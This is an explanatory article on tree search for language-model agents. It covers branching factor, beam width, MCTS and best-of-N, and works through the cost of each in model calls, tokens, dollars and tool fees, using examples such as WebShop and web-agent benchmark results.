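# Tree Search for LLM Agents: Branching Factor, Beam Width and the Number of Model Calls

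## An agent's run as a tree of choices

Tree search for LLM agents is a family of methods that try more than one course of action before settling on one. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that reads and writes text. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to act in an environment, such as a website, a computer's command line or a game. The program repeatedly shows the model the current state of the environment, carries out the action the model chooses, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can make hundreds of tool calls before the model writes a message for the user instead of requesting another tool, which ends the loop.

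Much of the research on search builds on a form of the loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. At each step the model reads the whole history of observations and actions and writes the next action, often after a short passage of reasoning that changes nothing in the environment. Each step takes one model call (one request to the language model). A mistake stays in the history, so the model reads it again at every later step.

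A shopping task shows how much harm an early mistake can do. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *WebShop*, a mock online store with 1.18 million real products, where an agent has to buy something that fits a written request. The agent types a query on the search page and clicks buttons everywhere else. Clicking "Buy" ends the task, and a formula grades the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well its type, features, options and price match the request.

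One request was for easy-to-install white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human tester searched in roughly those words, opened a product, went back, shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", opened a different product, picked the size and colour, and bought it, earning the full score of 1. An agent trained by the researchers searched once, clicked one item and bought it without choosing a size, earning 0.2.

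If a product doesn't come in 66 inches, every size the agent can click on its page is wrong. WebShop has a "Back to Search" button, so the agent can correct the mistake until it clicks "Buy", but it has to notice the mistake first, and agents often don't. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent asked to put two kinds of canned fruit from one brand on a comparison list. It added the first can, went back to the homepage at the third step, and never found the second. Errors like this compound with each step, and some actions, such as placing an order, are hard to undo.

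### Turning the run into a tree

The possible runs of a shopping agent form a tree. The search page is at the top, with a line leading down from it for each query the agent might type. Each line ends at a page of results, from which more lines lead to products, then to sizes and colours, then to "Buy". The points in the tree are nodes and the lines are actions. Each node represents a state, which consists of the agent's history and the condition of the environment, such as which page is open and what is in the basket. A complete run is one path from the top node (the root) to a purchase. An agent without tree search follows a single path and learns nothing about the others.

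Suppose the model proposes three queries from the search page: the request in its original words, "easy install white blackout shades", and "66 x 66 blackout shades". Suppose only the last leads to shades in the right size. This is plausible in WebShop because, as Yao and colleagues noticed, product texts tend to write dimensions with symbols instead of words like "inches" and "width".

Expansion means picking a node and generating one or more next actions from it. The branching factor, b, is the number of different next actions the search tries from one node, so here b is 3. It isn't the number of actions the page allows. A search box, for example, accepts any text, but the search tries only the few queries the model generates.

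Depth, d, is the number of steps the search looks ahead. At a depth of one, the search reaches three pages of results, which may look equally good. At a depth of two, it reaches the product pages with their lists of sizes, where the difference between the queries first becomes visible. The purchase is five steps down: query, product, size, colour, "Buy".

With b at 3 everywhere, a tree five steps deep has 363 nodes below the root, so a search also needs a limit on total work, called the search budget, c. Koh and colleagues count it in expansions and allow 20 before the agent must commit to the best path found. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026), the budget is a number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Others count model calls or tool calls, so a value of c is hard to interpret without its unit.

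The search also needs a scorer, which rates states or finished answers to show which nodes look promising. The scorer may be a prompted model, a reward model trained for the purpose or, for code, a test suite. Papers also call it a value function, critic, verifier or evaluator. Koh and colleagues show a model the request and the agent's screenshots and ask whether the task has succeeded, has failed, or is on its way to success. They count these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5, and average 20 of them to get the score. A scorer can be wrong, and its errors matter more when it has more candidates to choose among.

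Backtracking means returning to an earlier state to try a different action. The search restores that state along with its shorter history, so the model chooses again with no record of the actions taken since. Clicking "Back to Search" on a website is different because it adds another action to the same path and leaves the earlier ones in the history. In text reasoning, backtracking only requires copying the earlier text, as *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) points out. On a website, the program also has to restore the site to its earlier state.

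### Branching factor and beam width

Beam width, k, is the number of partial runs that the search keeps after each step. People confuse it with the branching factor, b, which is the number of options tried from each of those runs, because raising either one makes the search "wider". With b = 3 and k = 2, the search tries three queries and keeps the two best pages of results, then tries three products from each page and keeps the two best of those six. With b = 6 and k = 1, it also compares six products at the second step, but they all come from the same page. If that page came from a bad query, the extra products don't help, whereas a larger k would have kept a page from another query.

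Papers also use different letters for these two quantities, which adds to the confusion. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a method for reasoning in text, uses k for the candidates from each state and b for the states it keeps, the reverse of the usage here. A later textbook, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes the same method with b for the candidates. Zhou and colleagues use k for the number of complete runs. *TSR* (2026), which collects training runs for agents by beam search, uses M and B. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which searches over text reasoning, uses n and k, and *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also for text, uses b and W.

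| Work | Actions tried from one node | Partial runs kept per step |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, Tree of Thoughts | k | b |
| Zhou and colleagues | n | no fixed number |
| Koh and colleagues | b | no fixed number |
| *TSR* | M | B |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | n | k |
| Xu and colleagues | b | W |

From here on, b is the number of actions tried from one node and k is the number of partial runs kept, even when a paper uses different letters.

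### Five ways through the same tree

Suppose the scorer gives the three pages of results 0.6 for the original wording, 0.55 for the "easy install" query and 0.5 for "66 x 66 blackout shades". The correct branch has the lowest score by a small margin, as can easily happen before any sizes are visible. Five common methods handle this differently, and only best-first search and Monte Carlo tree search can return to a branch after passing it over.

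A single greedy run takes the model's first choice at every step, so its branching factor b and beam width k are both 1. The agent types the request in its original words, opens a product, and continues from there. It needs no scorer, but it can recover from a bad choice only if the model detects the problem and clicks back.

Best-of-N runs N complete attempts independently and keeps the one that the scorer rates highest. The attempts share only the root. If most of them begin with the same query, the method repeats that query in each one, and an attempt that goes wrong at the first step still runs to the end. Koh and colleagues also note a drawback on a real shopping site, where each attempt is scored only after it finishes and may already have bought something.

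Beam search extends k partial runs by b actions each, keeps the best k results and discards the rest. With k = 2, it keeps the pages that scored 0.6 and 0.55 and drops the one that scored 0.5. None of the products on the two remaining pages comes in 66 inches, so the search can only choose the least bad of them. With k = 3, it would also have kept the page that scored 0.5, which came from the right query. Xu and colleagues call this pruning "irreversible" and warn that a noisy scorer can leave every surviving run on a wrong path.

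Best-first search keeps a list, the frontier, of every node it has reached but not yet expanded, and always expands the highest-scored one, wherever it lies in the tree. It too starts with the page at 0.6. If the products there score 0.3 once their sizes are visible, the search next expands the page at 0.55, and if the products there also score low, the page at 0.5. The search never discards an unexpanded node, but a low-scored one may still be unexpanded when the budget runs out.

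Now suppose that the products under the first query keep scoring 0.6, perhaps because the scorer pays little attention to size. Best-first search would then stay in that part of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has a remedy: it chooses where to expand by weighing a branch's average score against how little the search has tried it. Each round starts at the root and walks down the tree, at every level taking the child with the highest value under a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It then expands the node it arrives at, scores the result, and uses that score to update the averages of all the nodes above. Zhou and colleagues give the rule as

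UCT(s) = V(s) + w · √( ln N(p) / N(s) )

where V(s) is the average score of the attempts that went through node s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(p) is the number of visits to its parent, and w is a weight. The first term favours branches that have scored well, and the second favours branches that the search has hardly tried.

In the example, suppose w is 0.2 and the root has been visited six times. Three of those visits went to the original wording, two to the "easy install" query and one to "66 x 66 blackout shades", and their averages are still 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. The value for the original wording is then 0.6 + 0.2 × √(ln 6 / 3), or about 0.75. The "easy install" query gets about 0.74 and "66 x 66 blackout shades" about 0.77, so the search tries the right query next even though it has the lowest average. A larger w would have led it there sooner. When w is zero, the second term disappears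 and only the scores count. Xu and colleagues note that their variant of MCTS then becomes greedy best-first search.

### From classical search to language agents

Tree search is much older than language models. In the 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which branch to follow. A*, the best-known best-first method, dates from 1968. Beam search comes from a 1976 speech recognition system, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) got its name in 2006 from work on game-playing programs. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined MCTS with neural networks.

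A game program has clear rules for which moves are legal and who has won, and it scores positions using hand-written rules or a learned function. Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al.) instead asks the language model itself to judge partial solutions. In one task, making 24 from four numbers, the model labels each intermediate step "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The paper uses two search orders. The breadth-first version keeps a fixed number of states at each step, which makes it a beam search. The depth-first version follows the most promising state until the score falls too low, then returns to its parent. The nodes held only text, and the search did not interact with websites or tools.

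Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which Zhou and colleagues first released in 2023, extended tree search from text to environments. It turns the ReAct loop into a tree and searches it with MCTS, on tasks that include WebShop. The model scores new states only after the environment has returned its response, so in WebShop the score takes the actual page into account. LATS then continues the chosen branch to the end of the task and passes the outcome back up the tree. If the attempt failed, the model writes a note on what went wrong and uses it in later attempts. LATS relies on the program being able to restore earlier states, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation.

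LATS also used a fixed branching factor. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues sampled five actions at every expansion for shopping, programming and question-answering tasks. Koh and colleagues likewise sampled five in their best-first search on realistic copies of websites. A constant branching factor is simple to implement, but the agent then samples five actions whether a page has one sensible button or an empty search box that could take many different queries.

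With a limit of sixty model calls, an agent could make twelve plain runs of five steps each. It could instead search a single tree, trying several queries, scoring the results and returning to the search page when the sizes don't match, but it might run out of calls before it reaches "Buy". Telling which is better takes an equal-cost comparison, in which every method has the same limit on calls, tokens or money. Many of the careful comparisons come from mathematics and code, where going back means copying some text and a wrong step does no damage, so their results may not hold for an agent on a website. In either setting, the question is how a search should divide a fixed number of calls between width and depth.

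## What a search costs in calls, tokens and tool use

Tree search uses model calls to propose actions and to score the resulting states. To compare methods, suppose a task takes ten steps (d = 10) and each proposal and each score takes one call. A single run then uses d calls, or 10, because it scores no states.

### Counting the calls

A full tree search tries b actions from every node, so it makes b proposals at the first step, b² at the second and b^d at the last, and it scores each resulting state once. With b = 4 and d = 10, that comes to 1,398,100 proposals and the same number of scorings, or about 2.8 million calls. The last step accounts for three quarters of them, and an eleventh step would roughly quadruple the total.

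Beam search avoids this growth by keeping only k partial runs. The first step starts from the root alone and takes b proposals. Each of the other d − 1 steps extends k runs by b actions, for a total of b + k·b·(d − 1) proposals, or roughly k·b·d. With b = 4, k = 3 and d = 10, that is 4 + 9 × 12 = 112 proposals. The search also scores all 112 resulting states to choose which runs to keep, so it makes 224 calls, against 10 for the single run. The number of calls grows linearly in each of k, b and d. Raising k from 3 to 4 adds 72 calls, raising b from 4 to 5 adds 56, and an eleventh step adds 24.

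Best-of-N requires N complete runs and one scoring call for each, a total of N(d + 1) calls. Twenty runs take 220 calls, so we could also make twenty independent attempts within the call budget of this modest beam search.

Best-first search and MCTS can run for as long as the user allows, so their number of calls depends on the cap c. If c counts expansions and the search scores every new state, best-first search makes up to 2bc calls. The beam search above expands 28 nodes (the root, then three at each of nine steps), and a best-first search with c = 28 makes up to the same 224 calls. It needs at least ten expansions to reach the end of the task, which leaves at most 18 for branches that go wrong.

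In MCTS, walking down from the root takes no model calls because it only looks up stored scores. Expanding a node takes 2b calls, as before. Some versions, such as LATS, then play the new branch to the end of the task, which takes more calls. At one call per step, a round takes at most 2b + d − 1 calls, or 17 here. If the search samples and scores four actions at every step of the playout, the first round takes 80.

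| Method | Calls | Example (d = 10, b = 4, k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | d | 10 |
| Full tree | 2(b + b² + … + b^d) | 2,796,200 |
| Beam search | 2b(1 + k(d − 1)) | 224 |
| Best-of-N | N(d + 1) | 220 with N = 20 |
| Best-first search | up to 2bc | 224 with c = 28 expansions |
| MCTS, one call per playout step | up to c(2b + d − 1) | 221 with c = 13 rounds |

### From calls to dollars

Model developers charge by the token, and an agent's later calls cost more than its earlier ones because the model processes a longer history each time.

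Suppose a web-browsing agent starts with 7,000 tokens of tool definitions, instructions and the user's request. This is realistic, since Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its browser tools alone as adding about 6,600 tokens to a request. It also lists an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, so if the model writes 500 tokens per proposal, each step adds 3,000 tokens to the history. The first call reads 7,000 tokens and the tenth reads 34,000. Over all ten calls, the model reads 205,000 tokens and writes 5,000. Suppose also that a scoring call reads the full history, including the newest page, and writes 100 tokens.

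Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, the single run costs $1.84. The beam search reads 5.1 million tokens, writes 67,200 and costs $43.84.

Most of that reading is repeated text, which developers charge less for through prefix caching. Their servers keep the result of processing the opening part of a prompt, and a later request that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it. This suits tree search because two branches share everything up to the point where they separate. Claude Fable 5.2 charges $0.20 per million tokens for a cache read, a fortieth of the normal input price. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same input and output prices as Fable 5.2 but charges $0.40 for cached input, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a comparison by ModelIndex.ai.

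Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prefix in the cache for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from shortly before GPT-6.2, has the same 1.25 multiplier for GPT-6 Astra. If that multiplier also applies to the newer models, new text costs $10 per million tokens the first time the model reads it. The table below uses that figure and assumes that every repeated prefix is still in the cache.

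| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | No caching | Cached, Fable 5.2 | Cached, GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 10 | 205,000 | 5,000 | $1.84 | $0.57 | $0.61 |
| Beam search | 224 | 5,144,000 | 67,200 | $43.84 | $7.08 | $8.04 |
| Best-of-20 | 220 | 4,840,000 | 102,000 | $42.80 | $11.00 | $11.84 |

Without caching, the beam search and the twenty runs cost nearly the same, as expected from their call counts. With caching on Fable 5.2, the twenty runs cost 55% more. Rereading is then so cheap that most of the cost comes from new pages and the model's own writing, and the twenty runs produce more of both. They take 200 actions in the environment, against 112 for the beam search. With caching, the beam search costs as much as about thirteen runs.

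The discount varies between developers. Google charges a tenth of the input price for cached tokens, plus an hourly storage fee. At Gemini 3.8 Flash prices, which hold until the end of 2026, the same beam search would cost about $4.11 without caching and about $0.87 with it, plus about $0.17 for each hour that Google stores all of the search's text.

Caching also depends on when the calls happen. Best-first search may return to a branch after its five-minute cache has expired. On Fable 5.2, reading a 34,000-token history from the cache costs less than a cent, while storing it again costs $0.34, more than half the price of a complete single run. Beam search rarely has this problem because it advances all its runs together.

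Long runs can also raise the price per token. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens in short contexts and $20 in long ones. Google doubles the input price of its third-generation Pro model for prompts above 200,000 tokens, which the example agent would reach after about 65 steps. Anthropic charges the same per-token rate for a 900,000-token request as for a short one.

### Fewer requests, cheaper scoring, less waiting

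A program can reduce the number of requests without changing the search. Some developers' interfaces return several outputs for one request and charge for the prompt once. The beam search could then get its four proposals per node from one request, which would cut proposal requests from 112 to 28 and total calls from 224 to 140. This would save about $14 on Fable 5.2 without caching but about $0.36 with it, since the repeated prompts were already cheap. A paper that counts requests and a paper that counts sampled actions could therefore report very different costs for the same search.

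Scoring accounts for about half of the beam search's cost in both cases, although the scorer writes only a sixth of the output tokens. Scoring is expensive because the model has to read every new page, including the nine out of twelve that the search then discards. If a test suite did the scoring, the model would never read the discarded pages, and the cached cost would fall from $7.08 to $3.58, plus the cost of running the tests. Scoring with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, would bring the total to about $4.31, but the saving is worthwhile only if the smaller model chooses well enough.

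In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend spending roughly 20 to 30% of a search's computation on evaluation, and warn that when evaluation takes most of the computation, too little is left for searching deeper. Most of the work they survey is on mathematics and code, where a state consists of text and a checker can often tell whether an answer is right. An agent's scorer may have to read a long history of web pages, so evaluation can easily take a larger share.

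Running calls in parallel shortens the user's wait but doesn't change the number of tokens. The beam search can send its twelve proposal calls at once and then its twelve scoring calls, so it finishes in 20 consecutive rounds. Best-of-20 takes only 11. A best-first search that expands one node at a time takes 56, because it needs each set of scores to choose the next node. Parallel calls can also cost more, because they can't reuse a shared prefix until one of them has finished storing it.

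Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. Anthropic's batch service halves token prices for requests that can wait, but this is little use to an agent that needs each answer before it can act.

### Adding the price of tools

Many agents also use tools that cost money. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches in addition to token charges, and Google charges $14 after a free allowance. If every action in the example were a one-cent search, the single run would cost ten cents more, the beam search $1.12 more and the twenty runs $2.00 more. The beam search figure assumes that returning to an earlier state adds no charge, which isn't true of every environment.

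Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, combined both expenses in one measure. Most of the team worked at Google, and they studied agents that answer difficult questions with a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. For a question x and an agent π, they define the cost as

C(x; π) = c_token(x; π) + Σ c_i(x; π) · P_i

c_token is the cost of tokens at the developer's prices, with separate rates for input, output and cached tokens. The sum runs over the tools, where c_i is the number of calls the agent made to tool i and P_i is the price of one call. Token and tool costs tend to rise together because whatever a tool returns is added to the model's input.

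Cost here means what an agent used, which can be far less than it was allowed to use. Liu and colleagues capped the number of calls a ReAct agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro could make to each tool, and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With a cap of 10, the agent averaged 7.9 searches and 5.2 cents per question and got 10.3% of the answers right. With a cap of 100, it averaged 14.2 searches and 9.9 cents and got 12.6% right. Raising the cap tenfold less than doubled both the searches and the cost. Two methods with the same cap may therefore have very different costs, so an equal cap isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

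Liu and colleagues also tried the two usual ways of getting an agent to do more work. In sequential scaling, they prompted the agent to keep searching whenever it offered an answer with tool calls left over. Accuracy improved for a while and then levelled off. In parallel scaling, they ran the agent several times independently, with a cap of 50 calls per tool for each run, and took a majority vote or the best-rated answer. The cap rarely mattered, since only 0.8% of the questions needed more calls.

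Daruki, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* that agents continuing a single run tend to use their tools shallowly and explore too little, while parallel runs repeat one another's tool calls, which adds to the cost. Their framework, CATS, divides a budget between the two approaches. They found that it gave higher accuracy with fewer tool calls and lower total cost.

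A tree can reduce the second drawback, because a search that branches after the first query pays for that query only once.

### What TreeSeeker spent and what it got

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports both the token use and the tool calls of a tree search built for deep search, which means answering questions that take many rounds of searching and reading on the web. A model first splits the question into sub-goals and starts a tree for each. The branches are different queries, sources or hypotheses.

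In every round, a controller chooses for each open sub-goal whether to continue a promising branch, try an uncertain one, or drop a branch and return to an earlier point. The controller is a model call. It rates each option's value, uncertainty and risk as low (0), medium (1) or high (2), and picks the option with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. Every eight rounds, another call summarises what each branch has found. A plain agent doesn't make these extra calls.

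Shi and colleagues measured the cost on XBench-DeepSearch, a benchmark of realistic research questions, and compared four other systems. Flash-Searcher works on several sub-goals in parallel on a fixed schedule. IterResearch rebuilds a compact workspace after each round, which keeps its history short. Tongyi-DeepSearch uses its own model, trained for search, while the other systems in the table all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last column gives each system's total tokens divided by its share of correct answers.

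| System | Input tokens (thousands) | Output tokens (thousands) | Tool calls | Correct | Tokens per correct answer (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterResearch | 342.2 | 66.5 | 18.5 | 44.0% | 0.93 |
| Tongyi-DeepSearch | 916.2 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 45.0% | 2.06 |
| LATS | 1,344.9 | 19.6 | 25.5 | 31.0% | 4.40 |
| TreeSeeker | 1,337.6 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 56.3% | 2.51 |
| Flash-Searcher | 1,445.0 | 29.6 | 90.2 | 50.7% | 2.91 |

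TreeSeeker used a total of 1.4158 million tokens, compared with 1.4746 million for Flash-Searcher, and made a fifth fewer tool calls. Its accuracy was also 5.6 percentage points higher. Shi and colleagues present this as better results for less computation, which is correct if computation is measured by total tokens.

TreeSeeker probably isn't cheaper than Flash-Searcher in dollars. It wrote 2.6 times as many output tokens, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on the models priced above. At $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and one cent per tool call, without caching, TreeSeeker would cost about $14.55 per question and Flash-Searcher about $13.65. Caching would probably widen the gap, since it lowers only the price of input. Many users would still find TreeSeeker's extra correct answers worth a 7% higher bill, but the claim that it spends less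 depends on counting input and output tokens equally.

Searches that use similar numbers of tokens can do very different amounts of work. TreeSeeker used about 4% more tokens than LATS, but it made 2.8 times as many tool calls and its accuracy was 25 percentage points higher. LATS used about 54,000 tokens per tool call and TreeSeeker about 20,000, so LATS probably used many of its tokens to reread long histories when proposing and scoring actions. TreeSeeker used 3.5 times as many tokens as IterResearch and scored 12.3 points higher.

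Some of the improvement came from the ability to change direction. When Shi and colleagues allowed the controller only to continue existing branches, the score fell from 56.3% to 48.0%, below Flash-Searcher's. On random samples of 100 questions from each of two other benchmarks, TreeSeeker led Flash-Searcher by 4.0 and 2.7 points, or about four and three questions, averaged over three runs. All of these tasks involve reading the web, where a wrong turn wastes money but does no damage.

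### Comparisons that leave out part of the cost

Researchers often compare methods that return the same number of finished candidates, but those methods can differ in cost. A beam search with k = 3 ends with three complete runs, so it would be compared with best-of-3. In the example, best-of-3 takes 33 calls and costs about $1.71 with caching on Fable 5.2, while the beam search takes 224 calls and costs $7.08. If the beam search wins, part of its advantage may come from spending four times as much. The beam search finishes twelve runs before its last cut, and best-of-12 is a closer match, at 132 calls and about $6.63.

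Matching systems on output tokens ignores the tokens they read. A trained reward model may read a whole history and return a single number, so almost none of its work is counted. Among the systems that Shi and colleagues tested, LATS generated 3.4 times fewer output tokens than IterResearch but used 3.3 times as many tokens when input was included.

Wei and colleagues propose that papers report four quantities separately: the computation spent on generating steps, on evaluating them and on verifying answers, and the time that passed. To add up the computation for a problem x, they use the approximation

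C_total(x) ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy(x) + 2 · P_eval · T_eval(x) + C_verify(x)

where P is the number of parameters in the model that proposes or scores, T is the number of tokens it processes, and C_verify is the cost of checks such as running tests. With this formula, a small scorer that reads a lot can come out cheaper than a large one that reads little. They also suggest reporting tokens per solved problem, the quantity in the last column of the table above. The approximation measures computation, so it has no place for the fee on a web search. Liu and colleagues' measure includes that fee but omits waiting time, which can differ fivefold between searches that cost about the same: 11 rounds of calls for best-of-20 and 56 for best-first search.

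## Branching factor: how many different actions to try

Raising b from 4 to 5 in the ten-step beam search adds 56 calls, a quarter of the previous total. The case for making these extra calls rests on four premises: the model proposes the right action at least some of the time, sampling more actions makes the right one more likely to be among the candidates, the scorer identifies it there, and enough budget remains to follow it to the end of the task.

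In WebShop, this means the model has to write the query "66 x 66 blackout shades" in one of its samples, the scorer has to rate the resulting page highly enough for the search to continue from it, and there must be enough calls left to reach "Buy". If any of these fails, the extra branches use up calls without correcting the size of the shades.

### What extra samples buy

Suppose the model proposes the right action with probability p in each sample, and the samples are independent. One sample misses with probability 1 − p and all b samples miss with probability (1 − p)^b, so the right action is among the candidates with probability

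1 − (1 − p)^b

| p | b = 1 | b = 3 | b = 5 | b = 10 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 6% | 10% | 18% | 33% |

Going from one sample to five helps most when each sample has a modest chance p of finding the right action. At p = 0.5, there is little left to gain after five. At p = 0.02, even 20 samples miss the action about two times out of three, and at p = 0 no branching factor helps. Tang, Chen and Lan (2026) list gaps in domain knowledge among the main causes of the remaining failures of *Agent Alpha*, their tree search for agents that operate a desktop computer. If the model has not learned that a menu exists, more samples are unlikely to include the action that opens it.

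The benefit compounds over a run. Suppose p, the chance that a sampled action is right, is 0.8 at each of five steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. A single run then succeeds 33% of the time. With two samples per step, the right action is available at all five steps 82% of the time, and with three samples, 96% of the time. This is probably the best argument for branching in agents, which take many steps.

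The benefit of branching depends heavily on the scorer, though. If the scorer picks a right candidate 90% of the time when there is one, three samples per step raise the success rate to 57%, and unlimited samples would raise it only to 59%. In this example, improving the scorer therefore helps more than increasing b beyond three.

### Samples repeat themselves

The formula counts samples, but a search needs different actions, and a language model often proposes the same one again and again. If the model chooses action i with probability p_i, then n samples include that action at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. Adding this up over all the actions gives the expected number of distinct ones:

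E[distinct actions] = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose a page has six sensible actions, and the model picks one 90% of the time and each of the other five 2% of the time. Five samples almost certainly include the most likely action, and they include each of the others with probability 0.096, so on average they yield 1 + 5 × 0.096, or about 1.5 distinct actions. Twenty samples yield about 2.7. If the model chose evenly among the six, five samples would yield about 3.6 distinct actions and twenty about 5.8.

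When the model's most likely action is right, repeating it wastes calls but does no other harm. When it is wrong, the search ends up with four or five copies of the same mistake, and any particular alternative has less than a one in ten chance of appearing among the five samples.

The nominal branching factor is the b in the program's settings, while the effective branching factor is the number of different, workable actions the search actually gets from a node. Papers nearly always report the nominal one.

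Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, a software toolkit for tree search, measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated a proposal on crosswords, where the agent fills in words on a grid. Whenever the program detected a duplicate, it raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.8 to 1.2. Over 127 calls, 81.1% of the proposals were still duplicates. The search visited 16 states and called the model an average of 7.9 times at each, which yielded about 24 new proposals, or 1.5 per state.

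Li and Tao explain that temperature adds randomness to the choice of each token, but differently worded outputs can still amount to the same action. Although they measured this in only one environment, the explanation would apply to any task in which the model writes its actions freely. Even when they supplied scores from the true answers, which removes the scorer as a source of error, the search completed none of 30 crosswords, while a single run completed two. The average share of correct clues did rise, from 10% to 23%.

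Some proposals are also impossible to carry out. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a search that collects training data for agents that use specialised software. It uses b = 10 at the first step and a smaller b at deeper steps. In a pilot run, only 53.8% of proposed actions passed validation, so ten proposals would leave about five branches, including any duplicates.

Programs have several ways to close the gap:

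- Merge near-identical actions. Tang and colleagues treat a click at position (300, 450) and a click at (300, 452) as the same click, and reject the second. Without this step, they argue, a search suffers from an "exploration illusion", in which the tree grows but reaches no new states.
- Show the model what it has already proposed. *VisInteract* (2026), a search for agents that turn questions about data into charts, adds a description of the existing sibling actions to the prompt and asks for something new. It then discards exact repeats. An exact-match test is cheap, but two differently written database queries can return the same rows and both pass.
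- Change the prompt between samples. Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, a tree search for websites, vary how much of the task history the model sees and which past runs it gets as examples.

*Chain-in-Tree* (2025) also groups equivalent samples, but uses the groups to measure what share of the samples falls into the largest one. On the six-action page that share would be around 0.9, a strong sign that there is little to branch on.

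### A few buttons, or any text at all

Duplicates are easiest to avoid when the possible actions form a short list. BlocksWorld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, allows only a few moves from each position. When the model repeats a move there, Li and Tao's program substitutes a valid one that the model hasn't chosen, so three branches are always three different moves. Search with b = 3 solved 20 of 30 BlocksWorld tasks and cost $21.99, while a single run solved 8 and cost $1.48.

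*JevSpawn* (2026) has the model first describe the possible actions as a set of fields with a limited number of values, such as a direction and a distance. The program then gets the model's probability for each combination and tries up to four of the most probable ones. This compares alternatives directly instead of relying on sampling to produce them. *JevSpawn* scored higher than all seven other agents on five of eight game and navigation tasks, with every agent running on Qwen3.8-27B.

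A search box has no fixed list of possible actions. In *VisInteract*, the model can write any database query or charting program, or ask the user any question. It can't try every option, so b is a guess at how many are worth trying. *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (2024) describes the same difficulty in text reasoning, where a badly chosen b makes the tree too shallow or too narrow. Some methods vary b during the search instead of guessing it in advance.

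Where an agent branches may matter as much as how many options it tries. *DARS* (2025), a search method for coding agents, compared branching at different types of action, such as opening a file, searching a directory or editing code. Branching at the actions that write code (edit, create and append) solved the most problems. This seems reasonable, because an agent that opens the wrong file can open another, while there are many ways to write a fix and most later steps depend on it. On websites, *Plan-MCTS* (2026) branches over plans instead of single actions, since two different clicks may serve the same plan.

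### Koh and colleagues' experiment on websites

The most fully documented test of branching on websites is from 2024, so its success rates reflect that year's models. Koh and colleagues ran best-first search on two benchmarks made of working copies of popular sites. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, and requires the agent to understand images. WebArena has 812 tasks on a wider range of sites. GPT-4o was both the agent and the scorer in the main experiments.

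Each round of the search begins with the highest-scored state on the frontier. The program restores that state by resetting the website and replaying the actions that led there. GPT-4o then rates the state 20 times, and the average becomes its score. If the score is high enough, the search stops. Otherwise GPT-4o writes 20 outputs, each proposing a next action, and the program keeps the b most frequent actions. Exact repeats count as one action, so the search gets b different actions if the 20 outputs contain that many. On the six-action page above, the outputs would contain more than three different actions only about one time in five, so a b of 5 would usually work the same as a b of 3.

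The search adds the new states to the frontier with their parent's score and gives each its own score only when it reaches that state, so it doesn't have to restore all of them immediately. After searching c states, the agent carries out the path to the best state found and starts a new search from there. It may take at most five actions in total.

The main experiments used b = 5, d = 5 and c = 20. A full tree with these settings has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 nodes below the root, and the search scores at most 20 states, about half of one percent of them. So c limits the amount of computation, while b and d determine the shape of the tree. In this design, a larger b doesn't require more output from the model, which writes 20 proposals whether the program keeps three of them or five. One search takes up to 20 rounds of scoring and 19 rounds of proposals, at 20 outputs each, or 780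 outputs.

If every path in a 20-node tree were five steps deep, each node could have only about 1.5 branches. The search therefore has to leave most of its permitted branches untried to reach the end of a task.

With these settings, search raised GPT-4o's success rate on VisualWebArena from 18.9% to 26.4%, or about 68 more tasks solved, and on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%. Search also helped weaker models on VisualWebArena, raising Llama-3-70B from 7.6% to 16.7% with GPT-4o as its scorer, and GPT-4o-mini from 9.1% to 14.4% while scoring its own states. GPT-4o with search and a cap of five actions also beat GPT-4o without search and a cap of 30 actions, which solved 19.8% of VisualWebArena tasks.

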